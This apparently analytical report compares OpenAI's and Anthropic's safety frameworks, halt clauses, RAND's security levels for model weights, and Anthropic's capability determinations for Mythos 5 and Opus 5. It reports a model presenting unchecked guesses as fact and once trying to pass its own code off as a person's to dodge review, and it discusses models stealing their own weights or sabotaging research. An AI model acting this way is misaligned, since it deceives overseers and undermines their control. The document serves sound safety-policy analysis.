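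The framework did not list the safeguards for a Critical model, but it required the model to score no worse than High on the same tests once staff had applied the protections they chose. The tier was therefore not undefined in the way that ASL-4 was.

The requirement also applied early, because a forecast that a model would become Critical was enough to trigger it. In OpenAI's example, staff discover a better prompting technique and calculate that a model in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training until mitigations are in place to keep the risk at High or below. It also strengthens its security against thieves who would now want the model and, before development takes the model to Critical, brings in an outside auditor if it can find a qualified one.

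OpenAI's halt allowed work that made the model safer to continue, and the Safety Advisory Group was to recommend steps that were as targeted and undisruptive as possible, with a pause as the last resort. The company also asked for dependable evidence that a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

A model trained to refuse may score low on the test because it declines to answer, while an attacker who can get around the refusals can still use the ability. The scores also do not reflect safeguards that leave the model's answers unchanged, such as monitoring accounts or giving access only to trusted users, although OpenAI suggested restricting access as a possible mitigation. OpenAI called the approach "flawed" when it abandoned the second round of testing in 2025.

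### What counts as Critical

OpenAI revised its definitions of Critical at the same time. The comparison below uses the plain-text copy of OpenAI (2023) and the 2025 version. A "zero-day" is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not know about.

| Area | Critical in December 2023 | Critical in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or helps anyone create a known one; or makes one from start to finish without human intervention, using connected equipment | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or makes a biological one from start to finish without human intervention, using connected equipment |
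| Cyberattacks | Develops working zero-days of every severity across all software projects, without human intervention; or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | Develops working zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention; or the same second alternative as before |
| AI research | Does AI research fully autonomously | Works as a superhuman research scientist; or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
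| Survival and replication | Supports and copies itself in the outside world with minimal instruction; or steals its own weights despite current security | No Critical level |
| Persuasion | Convinces almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Outside the framework |

The definition of Critical became easier to meet for cybersecurity, since a model no longer has to be able to attack all software. For weapons, it mostly became harder to meet. A model that could guide an untrained person in making a known biological weapon was Critical in 2023, but under the 2025 text it would count as High, which restricts release but does not stop development.

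Moving survival and replication out of the tier also removed a requirement to halt. Under the beta, OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model that could copy itself and fund its own operation, unless safeguards lowered its score. In 2025 the company placed this ability among its "research categories", saying the threat was not yet well enough understood. Its listed response to a model with the ability was to make the category a tracked one, with no requirement to halt development.

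OpenAI's Critical level for AI research is well above Anthropic's comparable threshold, AI R&D-5. OpenAI's level requires progress at about five times the 2024 rate, whereas Anthropic's required about twice the earlier average rate. The companies measure progress differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Anthropic's tier would have taken effect sooner.

### OpenAI's explicit halt

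OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) contains the clearest halt requirement in any of these texts. For Critical models in each of the three remaining categories, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI staff now identify each way that severe harm could occur, choose safeguards against it, and decide how to measure whether they work and what result is good enough. The Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This process, which replaced a pass mark, is a better way to assess safeguards than rerunning the same test on a model, because it covers monitoring and access controls and deals separately with malicious users and misaligned models.

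The 2025 text also defines less for the Critical tier than the beta did. Its required security controls and sample safeguards are for High models. The beta specified the result a team with a Critical model had to achieve, but now the team has to wait for the company to write a standard, which could be stricter or more lenient than the beta's.

The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI must write its standard and then meet it before continuing. The halt clause alone would let work resume once the company published the standard. Someone relying on that reading might point out that OpenAI placed the clause in a column headed "guidelines".

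The clause is also unclear about what has to stop. The beta restricted further development of a particular model and exempted safety work. The 2025 clause has no exemption and does not specify whether "further development" means that model, its successors or something wider. Limiting it to that model fits the rest of the text, which discusses safeguards model by model, but would let the company train a similar model from scratch until that one also reached Critical.

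OpenAI did not expect to use the halt clause. It wrote that it had no Critical models and that "we expect to further update" the framework before any model reached that level. This expectation was weaker than Anthropic's 2025 promise to describe safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them. The halt clause would apply only if OpenAI had not defined the Critical safeguards in time, and in 2026 it had to decide what the clause required for its Astra model.

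The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safety drills at least once a year, partly to see how the organisation would respond under pressure from its business and culture. In 2025, OpenAI gave these drills lower priority in favour of continuously trying to break its safeguards. Those tests can reveal a weak safeguard, but they don't give managers practice in stopping a project.

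### The tiers side by side

The table covers the undefined and partly defined tiers in the two companies' policies.

| Text and threshold | Required safeguard | Specified? | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023: ASL-4 | ASL-4 containment measures | No, only a sketch | Training, when a model comes close to the level |
| OpenAI, December 2023: Critical | Mitigations that bring the score down to high or below | The result, but not the means | Further development of the model, except safety work |
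| Anthropic, October 2024: AI research | At least ASL-3 security, with more expected | Partly | Training of comparable or stronger models without ASL-3 security |
| OpenAI, April 2025: Critical | Safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | No | "Further development" |
| Anthropic, May 2025: CBRN-4 | ASL-4 deployment and security standards, as an expectation | No | Training and deployment, until the company describes the safeguards |
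| Anthropic, May 2025: AI R&D-5 | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a case that the model is not pursuing harmful goals | Only the aim of resisting theft by states | Training and deployment, until the company describes the safeguards |

METR found in its 2025 comparison that Google DeepMind and Meta also set conditions for halting development. OpenAI based its criteria for which risks to track partly on Meta's framework.

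### Why the companies left them blank

Anthropic explained in 2023 why it had not yet defined safeguards for ASL-4 models. Regulators wrote the biosafety levels for pathogens that already existed and could be studied, but nobody had built an ASL-4 model. Anthropic said any safeguards it wrote in advance would "almost certainly not stand the test of time", so it preferred to define each level as it approached that level.

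Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. In 2023 it treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for ASL-3, and drew up five sample tasks, such as building a simple worm that spreads to poorly protected machines. A model would trigger the warning if it passed at least half of the tasks in the final test. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that abilities at this level did not need ASL-3 and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing. A sceptic could say that Anthropic relaxed the rule as it became inconvenient, and the published texts are consistent with either explanation.

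Ignorance about future models is a weaker excuse for leaving security requirements undefined. Protecting a model file from a foreign intelligence service doesn't depend much on what the model can do, and governments have long experience guarding secrets. Anthropic's 2023 sketch already mentioned the kind of facilities and software protection that intelligence agencies use, but in May 2025 its ASL-4 security standard still consisted of a single aim. Turning an aim into requirements an auditor can check takes real work, but the company had done it for ASL-3.

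Anthropic argued that a conditional pause encourages safety research, and that engineers could use the strongest models from the capability tier below to do it. If rivals adopted the same rule, they would compete to solve safety problems. This incentive does not require a detailed standard, but it is stronger if engineers know what the safeguards must achieve.

OpenAI said less about the gap. In 2023 it called its levels and thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. It planned to forecast risks and build a schedule around them because, it said, some mitigations, such as better security, take a long time to prepare. In 2025 it wrote that many of its sample safeguards, which covered only High models, needed further research.

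### Whether a blank tier promises anything

The main criticism of these tiers is that the company writes the missing standard itself, probably when a valuable model is nearly finished and it knows exactly which safeguards it has. The easiest standard to write is then one that those safeguards already meet. Until the standard exists, outsiders can check only whether the company meets its deadline for writing it, and Anthropic moved its deadline from the arrival of ASL-3 models to the arrival of models that needed ASL-4.

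Early reviewers of OpenAI's beta framework worried more about the thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was very happy that the document existed but found it vague, thought the Critical thresholds seemed too high, and warned that it depended on people honouring its spirit. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a December 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favoured public conditions set in advance. Its writer later withdrew most of the praise and hoped that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version. A conditional rule usually takes effect only once the dangerous model exists, and a high threshold makes this problem worse.

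Defenders can answer that, on a strict reading, a missing standard is itself a reason to stop. This is a good answer for OpenAI's 2025 text, which explicitly requires a halt. It is less convincing for Anthropic's CBRN-4, where the reader has to infer that requirement by combining several clauses.

Anthropic also had to define the missing safeguards publicly, because it had to publish any change to its policy before the change took effect. A lenient standard would therefore have been visible to staff, journalists and rivals. OpenAI changes its framework through the same internal process it uses for decisions about models, although the board can overrule the result. However, publicity did not stop Anthropic from narrowing its ASL-3 security standard eight days before the standard applied.

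Writing a detailed standard too early could also do harm. If Anthropic had published ASL-4 measures in 2023 and they had proved too weak, the company could have met them and gone ahead with a dangerous model without breaking its commitment. Because the tier was undefined, the company at least had to reconsider what measures were needed.

A developer can avoid both problems by fixing the result and leaving the method open, as OpenAI's beta did with its pass mark. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers a numerical version for thresholds. A company might, for example, treat a model as ASL-3 if its annual risk without safeguards was above 1 in a million, and as ASL-4 if it was above 1 in 10,000. These thresholds would determine when a tier applies but not what its safeguards must achieve, so the company would also need a limit on the risk that remains with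 safeguards in place. Such a limit is harder to rewrite quietly than a list of measures, but someone has to estimate the risk, and for abilities that no model has yet shown, the estimate would be largely guesswork.

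## Security against theft by states, and whether anyone can provide it

Developers have left most safeguards for their highest tiers undefined, but researchers have described one in detail, the protection of model weights from theft by a powerful state. RAND, an American research institute, listed the measures this would take in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and judged that nobody could yet implement all of them. Developers therefore cannot yet meet the requirements of a tier that includes these measures, and the length of the halt depends on how soon someone can build them.

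The institute's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used most of these methods.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an operation. ("OC" stands for operational capacity.)

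| Category | Roughly comparable to | Budget up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
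| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and state support, for a year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these categories. A system at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4), while SL5 covers the most capable states' top-priority operations (OC5). An OC5 operation can have a hundred times the budget of an OC4 one. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they run only a handful at OC5.

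The researchers also estimated the minimum set of measures for each level. They meant these lists as a guide for security teams, not as a standard for certifying companies.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

The first two levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as encrypting the weights, installing updates quickly and guarding data centres. They do not protect against a company's own employees.

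SL3 protects model weights mainly by making them hard to copy. The company keeps them in a few central places, and staff work with them only through restricted interfaces. In one arrangement, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends back at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. No more than 100 people should have this kind of access, and no more than 20 should be able to make copies of the weights. The company also needs two independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely.

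At SL4, the company has to assume that attackers know about software flaws that nobody else has found, so it can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most important points. It stores the weights on separate machines and uses cables or other hardware to limit everything those machines send out to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights each year. Specialised chips that cannot run arbitrary code handle all requests from outside. The company has four independent layers of defence and a security team of about 100 people that can veto product decisions. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these conditions, which is a problem for developers that rent their computing.

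SL5 requires the company to store the weights either on a network with no outside connection or inside tamperproof devices that can run the model but cannot output its weights. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. The company builds its own software and hardware or gets them from sources that the national security community would trust, and it protects the weights to a standard equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. Senior staff may need bodyguards, and the number of independent layers rises to eight.

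### Why SL5 was out of reach

RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that achieving it would require help from the national security community. It thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. But RAND left out measures that needed novel research or might never work, so SL5 described security that nobody had built yet. That is a less serious obstacle than a safeguard that nobody knows how to design.

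#### Hardware and suppliers

The most important missing piece was the tamperproof device. Companies already use similar devices, called hardware security modules, to guard small secrets such as encryption keys. An AI model is far larger and runs across many chips. Engineers would have to keep the weights synchronised between chips during training and stop an attacker from reconstructing them from the model's answers. The researchers knew of no device that did this.

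The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing, in which a chip processes data inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine cannot read. In 2024, confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against someone with physical access. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group developing a standard for this level. According to its *Security Architecture*, current AI chips fall short of what SL5 requires. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to isolate memory and check code, and commercial designs still do not try to stop physical attacks.

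Popular machine-learning tools depend on many other pieces of software, and RAND doubted the tools would pass even the stricter reviews at SL4. A company would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own.

#### Insiders

A state can bribe or threaten an employee, or get its own agent hired. Some of the experts insisted that a company could not protect its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to them to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

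For SL4, RAND recommended a programme like the one the US military uses to check the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible. An ordinary employer cannot easily run such checks alone. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to cover.

AI models are also potential insider threats. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* covers misaligned or compromised models that try to sabotage research or steal their own weights. This risk makes it harder to automate research safely, because an AI agent that trains or modifies other models may need access that the rules restrict for people.

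#### Isolation from the network

Most AI companies make money by letting customers use their models over the internet, which is impossible on a fully isolated network. RAND expected isolated networks to hold the training systems and much of the research, and tamperproof devices to serve customers. It thought more research was needed before a company could sell access to a model under SL5.

Even an isolated network has to let some data out, and the benchmark allows 50 gigabytes a month. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take 20 months. But thieves can compress weights, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous, so the researchers advised companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. A thief could then take a usable copy within two months if nobody noticed. The benchmark therefore also requires several people to approve each export. The limits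 would offer less protection if much smaller models became dangerous.

The experts also disagreed about output limits in general. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

#### The cost to research

Researchers need to change a model's weights, find out why it misbehaves and study its internal workings. RAND noted that popular software for the last two tasks, debugging and interpretability, gives users full access to the weights, which would break the rules even at SL3. Rules that protect a dangerous model could therefore slow some of the work to make it safe. Better interfaces would reduce the delay, but someone would first have to build them.

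Securing a model's weights leaves the methods used to train the model exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state with enough chips and skilled engineers could use stolen methods to train a comparable model itself. An employee could reveal such a method in a conversation.

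At the top two levels, protecting this knowledge could mean dividing research among closed groups and restricting researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to reduce productivity more than protecting weights does, because the knowledge is spread across people, documents and conversations. A company that met SL5 for its weights could still lose much of what a rival state wants.

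### Where security stands in late 2026

There is little public evidence on companies' security. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker pointed out that companies do not publish their security levels. The speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work. A summary of the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also puts most of them at SL2 or SL3. These are outsiders' estimates and may be out of date.

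Anthropic's ASL-3 is the best-documented case. It covers roughly the attackers in OC3, except for the insiders Anthropic excluded, and the company assessed it itself. Security staff make up 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees, close to RAND's SL3 benchmark of 5 per cent of staff or two dozen people, whichever is larger.

According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reached the same conclusion about existing data centres and AI companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used standards were not written for AI training, so certification under one of them is little evidence that a data centre could stop a state from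 stealing a model.

#### A standard for SL5

The most direct attempt to fill the gap is the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in March and updated in June. The group wrote it with AI companies, government partners and security experts. Its 43 requirements extend a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

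This first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead. Many other controls are still to come, and the group expects to revise the text substantially. The group also acknowledges that private methods may not meet some requirements and that the government may have to step in.

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it thinks they need to start now. Once a company has prepared, the group wants it to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to (SL5 Task Force, 2026). According to a staff profile published by MATS, a research training programme, the group is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers. These are prototypes, and a company could not yet train its next model in one.

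#### What governments are doing

NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft published in July, examines threats to AI data centres, identifies gaps in their security and offers basic recommendations. RAND has studied how the government could get developers to comply with security standards, drawing on the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries. It found that such a system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance, but the NIST draft's recommendations are not enforceable.

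Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not produce enough security. A company whose model is stolen loses valuable property, but the rest of society would bear most of the harm from the model's misuse. On this argument, a company that invests only to protect its own interests will stop well short of SL5. Developers would have less reason to underinvest if the state paid part of the cost or required the same security of their competitors.

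Estimates of the time needed are rough. The forum post's summary gives up to five years of research and development, with massive investment. The standard's target of 2028 or 2029 is sooner, but that is for having the option of SL5, which a company would still have to activate. The cost is hard to estimate reliably until someone has built the specialised hardware.

### Which frameworks ask for state-level security

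Anthropic made the clearest connection between a capability and security against theft by states when its May 2025 policy applied the ASL-4 requirement to models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic never published a detailed ASL-4 standard, so it was unclear whether the requirement meant protection against states' routine operations or their top-priority ones. Anthropic cited RAND's finding about SL5 as a reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

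OpenAI left its Critical standard undefined, so it set no level of protection against states. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework recommended that the whole industry adopt security levels based on RAND's scale, but made the company's own adoption depend partly on what other developers did. Such a recommendation does not halt a company whose rivals have weaker security.

The SL5 standard lets each company decide which of its models need SL5. RAND's levels likewise describe what it takes to stop each kind of attacker but do not specify which models need that protection. The if-then commitment therefore still has to come from a company's framework or a law.

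### Whether the requirement is a ban in effect

RAND's finding that protection against states is impossible applies only to SL5, so it does not show that every rule requiring such protection is a ban in effect, as a developer might argue. SL4, which is meant to stop most standard operations by states, is demanding and expensive, but RAND did not call it impossible. A policy that said "states" without specifying which operations could therefore have been achievable.

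The experts also disagreed about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures were already enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, several companies may be close to meeting the requirement, and if the second is right, the halt is permanent. Under a framework that requires a result, such as resisting top-priority theft, whether a company halts depends on which group it believes. A framework that requires a list of measures avoids this problem, but those measures may not prevent theft.

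Protecting fewer systems makes SL5 much more achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that would run finished models but not train them. They would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that key components behave as intended. RAND says engineers could build these centres now with proven technology, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. The centres would restrict software changes and tightly limit connections and physical access, so they would suit national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

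The proposal weakens the claim that SL5 is impossible, but it would not let a company carry on as usual. How much a strict SL5 rule would stop depends on the activity:

| Activity | Prospects in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keeping a finished model offline and unused | Probably within reach, since isolation is easiest when nobody needs the model |
| Running a finished model for a few approved users | Possible with an inference-only centre, once someone builds one |
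| Training a new model | Needs an isolated facility built for the purpose; the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029 |
| Serving the public over the internet | Needs specialised hardware that RAND could not find in 2024 |

For a company that earns its money from public access, the rule would come close to a ban on selling the model and would also stop training until a suitable facility was ready. It would be much less restrictive for a government laboratory with few users.

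Partial measures do not satisfy a rule that requires SL5, but they can reduce the risk. Hardware limits on outgoing data make theft slower and easier to notice, though a state might eventually get around them. A company could reasonably argue that the most valuable measures are worth adopting before the full set exists. But it could use the same argument as an excuse to replace the requirement with whatever it has already done.

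Government help would change the outcome most, but the developer cannot count on it. The government would have to decide to vet staff, share intelligence or approve suppliers, much as California's utilities depended on the federal government to approve a means of disposing of nuclear waste. A developer that commits to halting when it lacks adequate safeguards therefore makes its progress depend on the government. In return for help, a government might ask for access to the model or a say in its use, and companies would have to weigh those demands against the consequences of stopping.

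### Weights need protection before anyone tests the model

A company saves copies of the weights from the first day of training, long before any test result triggers a requirement for stronger security. By then a thief may already have a copy, and the company cannot undo the theft. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

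A state can still steal a model's weights after the company stops development. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 2 per cent chance each month of stealing the weights under the company's current security. The model is dangerous for three months before the company recognises it, and the company then takes six months to activate SL5. The chance of theft over those nine months is about 17 per cent, whether or not training has stopped. If the company instead moves every copy to secure offline storage as soon as it recognises the danger, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Moving the weights offline quickly therefore reduces this risk more than pausing the next training run.

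Early warnings help, but they give a company less time than it needs. In 2023 Anthropic set its tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute expected to make a model dangerous. At the growth rates it later estimated for 2018 to 2024, a sixfold increase would take six to nine months, depending on whether improvements made after training are included. If a model narrowly missed triggering one round of tests, the warning could shrink to one or two months. Six to nine months might be enough to activate SL5 at a site that is ready for it, but not to plan and build one.

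A rule could set the security requirement before training begins, based on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. OpenAI's 2023 framework used forecasts this way, but it required the company only to strengthen its security and did not name a level. RAND's design for SL5 goes further by placing training inside an isolated network and letting the weights leave only in sealed devices. A company following that design would have to pay for the facility before knowing whether the model would need it.

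The decision about whether to build state-level security is harder to postpone than most safety decisions. IAPS says that adding security to a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper, and that some features are impossible to add later. The data centres companies are planning now will probably hold the models that reach capability thresholds, so companies have to choose between ordinary and state-level security years before they have any test results.

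## Deciding whether a model has reached the tier

A safeguard requirement takes effect only when the developer makes a threshold determination, a formal decision on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The test results are often inconclusive, so the outcome depends largely on what the developer does when it is unsure.

### Two rules for an unclear result

A developer can apply a tier's safeguards whenever it hasn't ruled out that the model has the relevant capability, or wait until it has shown that the model does. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the first rule, so Claude Opus 4 received ASL-3 safeguards although nobody had established that it needed them.

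Suppose that, before testing a new model, evaluators give it a 30 per cent chance of being above the threshold. The test is easier than the real task, so 95 per cent of models above the threshold pass it, but so do 50 per cent of those below. Out of 1,000 such models, 285 of the 300 above the threshold would pass, as would 350 of the 700 below it. A model that passes therefore has a 285/635, or about 45 per cent, chance of being above the threshold. For a model that fails, the chance is about 4 per cent.

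If one developer acts whenever the probability is above 5 per cent and another waits until it is above 90 per cent, then after a pass the first has to add safeguards, or halt if it has none, while the second carries on. Across the 1,000 models, the first developer acts on 635, of which 350 did not need it, and misses 15 of the 300 dangerous ones. The second acts on none, so all 300 are left unprotected.

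Five independent passes would raise the probability that a model is above the line to about 91 per cent. Real tests provide less evidence because they overlap, and a model that passes one without the dangerous ability will probably pass the next for the same reason. Tests also become less informative as models improve. Once 99 per cent of models above the line and 90 per cent of those below it pass a test, a pass raises the probability only from 30 to 32 per cent.

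If acting would prevent all the harm, it is worthwhile when the probability that the model has reached the tier is higher than the cost of acting divided by the harm. For a safeguard that costs 1 unit and a harm of 20, that cut-off is 5 per cent. If the company has no safeguard and must halt at a cost of 10 units, the cut-off rises to 50 per cent, and the pass in the example no longer justifies acting. A more dangerous tier should lower the cut-off, because the harm is greater. But the company pays for the halt while other people would suffer most of the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses will set the cut-off too high.

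### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it reported that its models had been in this position for some time. They passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were unclear. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

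The company applied the safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and the uncertainty made them harder to persuade. A company can justify protecting its own product by saying that it cannot rule out a danger, but that is a weak argument for asking everyone else to accept the same burdens.

### Novel biological weapons

Anthropic's new policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, which is close to the earlier CBRN-3 threshold, covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. Under the definition in force since 26 May 2026, a model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing new weapons.

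Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, applies both thresholds to a single model released in two forms. Fable 5 is public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 has some of them removed and goes only to vetted partners. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, although it said it was hard to be fully confident. It judged that the model was close to CB-2 but had not reached it.

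The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from an exercise on crop disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered rice fungus with help from Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, the sample was small and Anthropic described no group that worked without the model, so it is unclear from the exercise whether the specialists would otherwise have won.

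Mythos 5 also did well on tests that the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics scored using unpublished data. In one, it had to predict how RNA sequences would perform and then design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market, and Mythos 5 scored above their 90th percentile on prediction.

The evidence that the model had not reached the tier came mostly from people who tried to use it for harmful projects. In one trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Experts found that the model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced an approach they considered new. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and went ahead with the plan anyway. Anthropic also gave less weight to short, well-defined tests, because in its experience AI does better on them than in real work.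 Anthropic had not tried any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it could not check whether they would work.

Anthropic still expected Mythos 5 to speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and to materially improve their chances of success. It therefore gave Fable 5 new classifiers that pass advanced biology requests to a weaker model, and started a programme to give vetted researchers fuller access. It kept its ASL-3 security, although it thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights. It called the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons low, but higher than for any earlier model.

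Outsiders took part in much of this work. The consultancy Deloitte ran a panel that attacked the model, and independent experts graded several exercises. But the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and the biological part of the system card contains no outside judgement on whether the model had crossed CB-2.

Anthropic had less evidence for its next decision, on Claude Opus 5, which was released in July. It ran only automated biology tests, arguing that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 on those tests and beat it on some. To show that Opus 5 was weaker overall, Anthropic relied partly on an experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first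 time and nothing the second, because it got stuck checking its own work.

There were three runs in total, and a fault like endless checking may be easy to fix with better instructions. Because of this decision, Opus 5 received the same level of protection as the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

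### Automated AI research

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress accelerates to two years' progress in one, the rate the old AI R&D-5 threshold required, for reasons that probably relate to automation.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the doubling in the second route refers to the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not to researchers' productivity. The rate of improvement is harder to double because it also depends on computing power. Anthropic had earlier estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year, with better algorithms and improvements made after training contributing a factor of 8.4. If researchers drive only those two, and doubling their productivity doubles the pace of both, effective compute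 would grow about 300-fold a year, which is 1.6 times the normal pace on a logarithmic scale. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive could therefore still be well short of the threshold.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience. Employees had used the model heavily before release and did not think it was close to replacing them, especially senior staff. Anthropic sampled 886 of these uses and had Claude pick out mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 cases, the model had presented an unchecked guess as fact. In one case, it tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review, but a permission check blocked it.

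These mistakes are good evidence that the model cannot replace the staff, but weaker evidence about acceleration, because an unreliable assistant can still make a research group much faster if people catch its errors. To assess acceleration, Anthropic used an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, which was above the trend of earlier models by about as much as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had been. Anthropic inferred that capabilities had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. Its internal measures of research speed, most of them unpublished, also showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI.

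Anthropic's older tests no longer helped, because Mythos 5 had exceeded the human benchmarks on all but one of them. Opus 5 scored 162.1, which Anthropic could not distinguish statistically from Mythos 5's score, and was the first Opus model to score above the old line. Anthropic did not think the trend had steepened further but called the picture "not conclusive". It also changed its description of AI's contribution from "well short" of doubling the pace of progress in June to "short" in July.

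A rule that requires a sustained doubling will trigger late, because the company can confirm one only after months of faster progress. Faster research also takes time to show up in a finished model's scores, so the index could look normal while the next model is already being developed much faster.

#### Outside checks

METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Anthropic, which published an excerpt of METR's findings, reports that the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved for METR before. It also misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research problem. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, but thought it was probably unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks "fully and reliably". This supports Anthropic's judgment that the model cannot replace researchers. On whether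 AI progress was accelerating, METR said only that the improvement looked roughly on trend, and that it wanted more time and information to answer more confidently.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) looks more closely at an earlier determination, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The case for it rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. A survey with that scale can show that most staff do not expect the model to cross the threshold, but it cannot rule out that the model will.

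Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but had received only summaries of the conversations. It also pointed out that the survey's title revealed its focus on ASL-4, and that one table contained questions about abilities "we don't expect to see".

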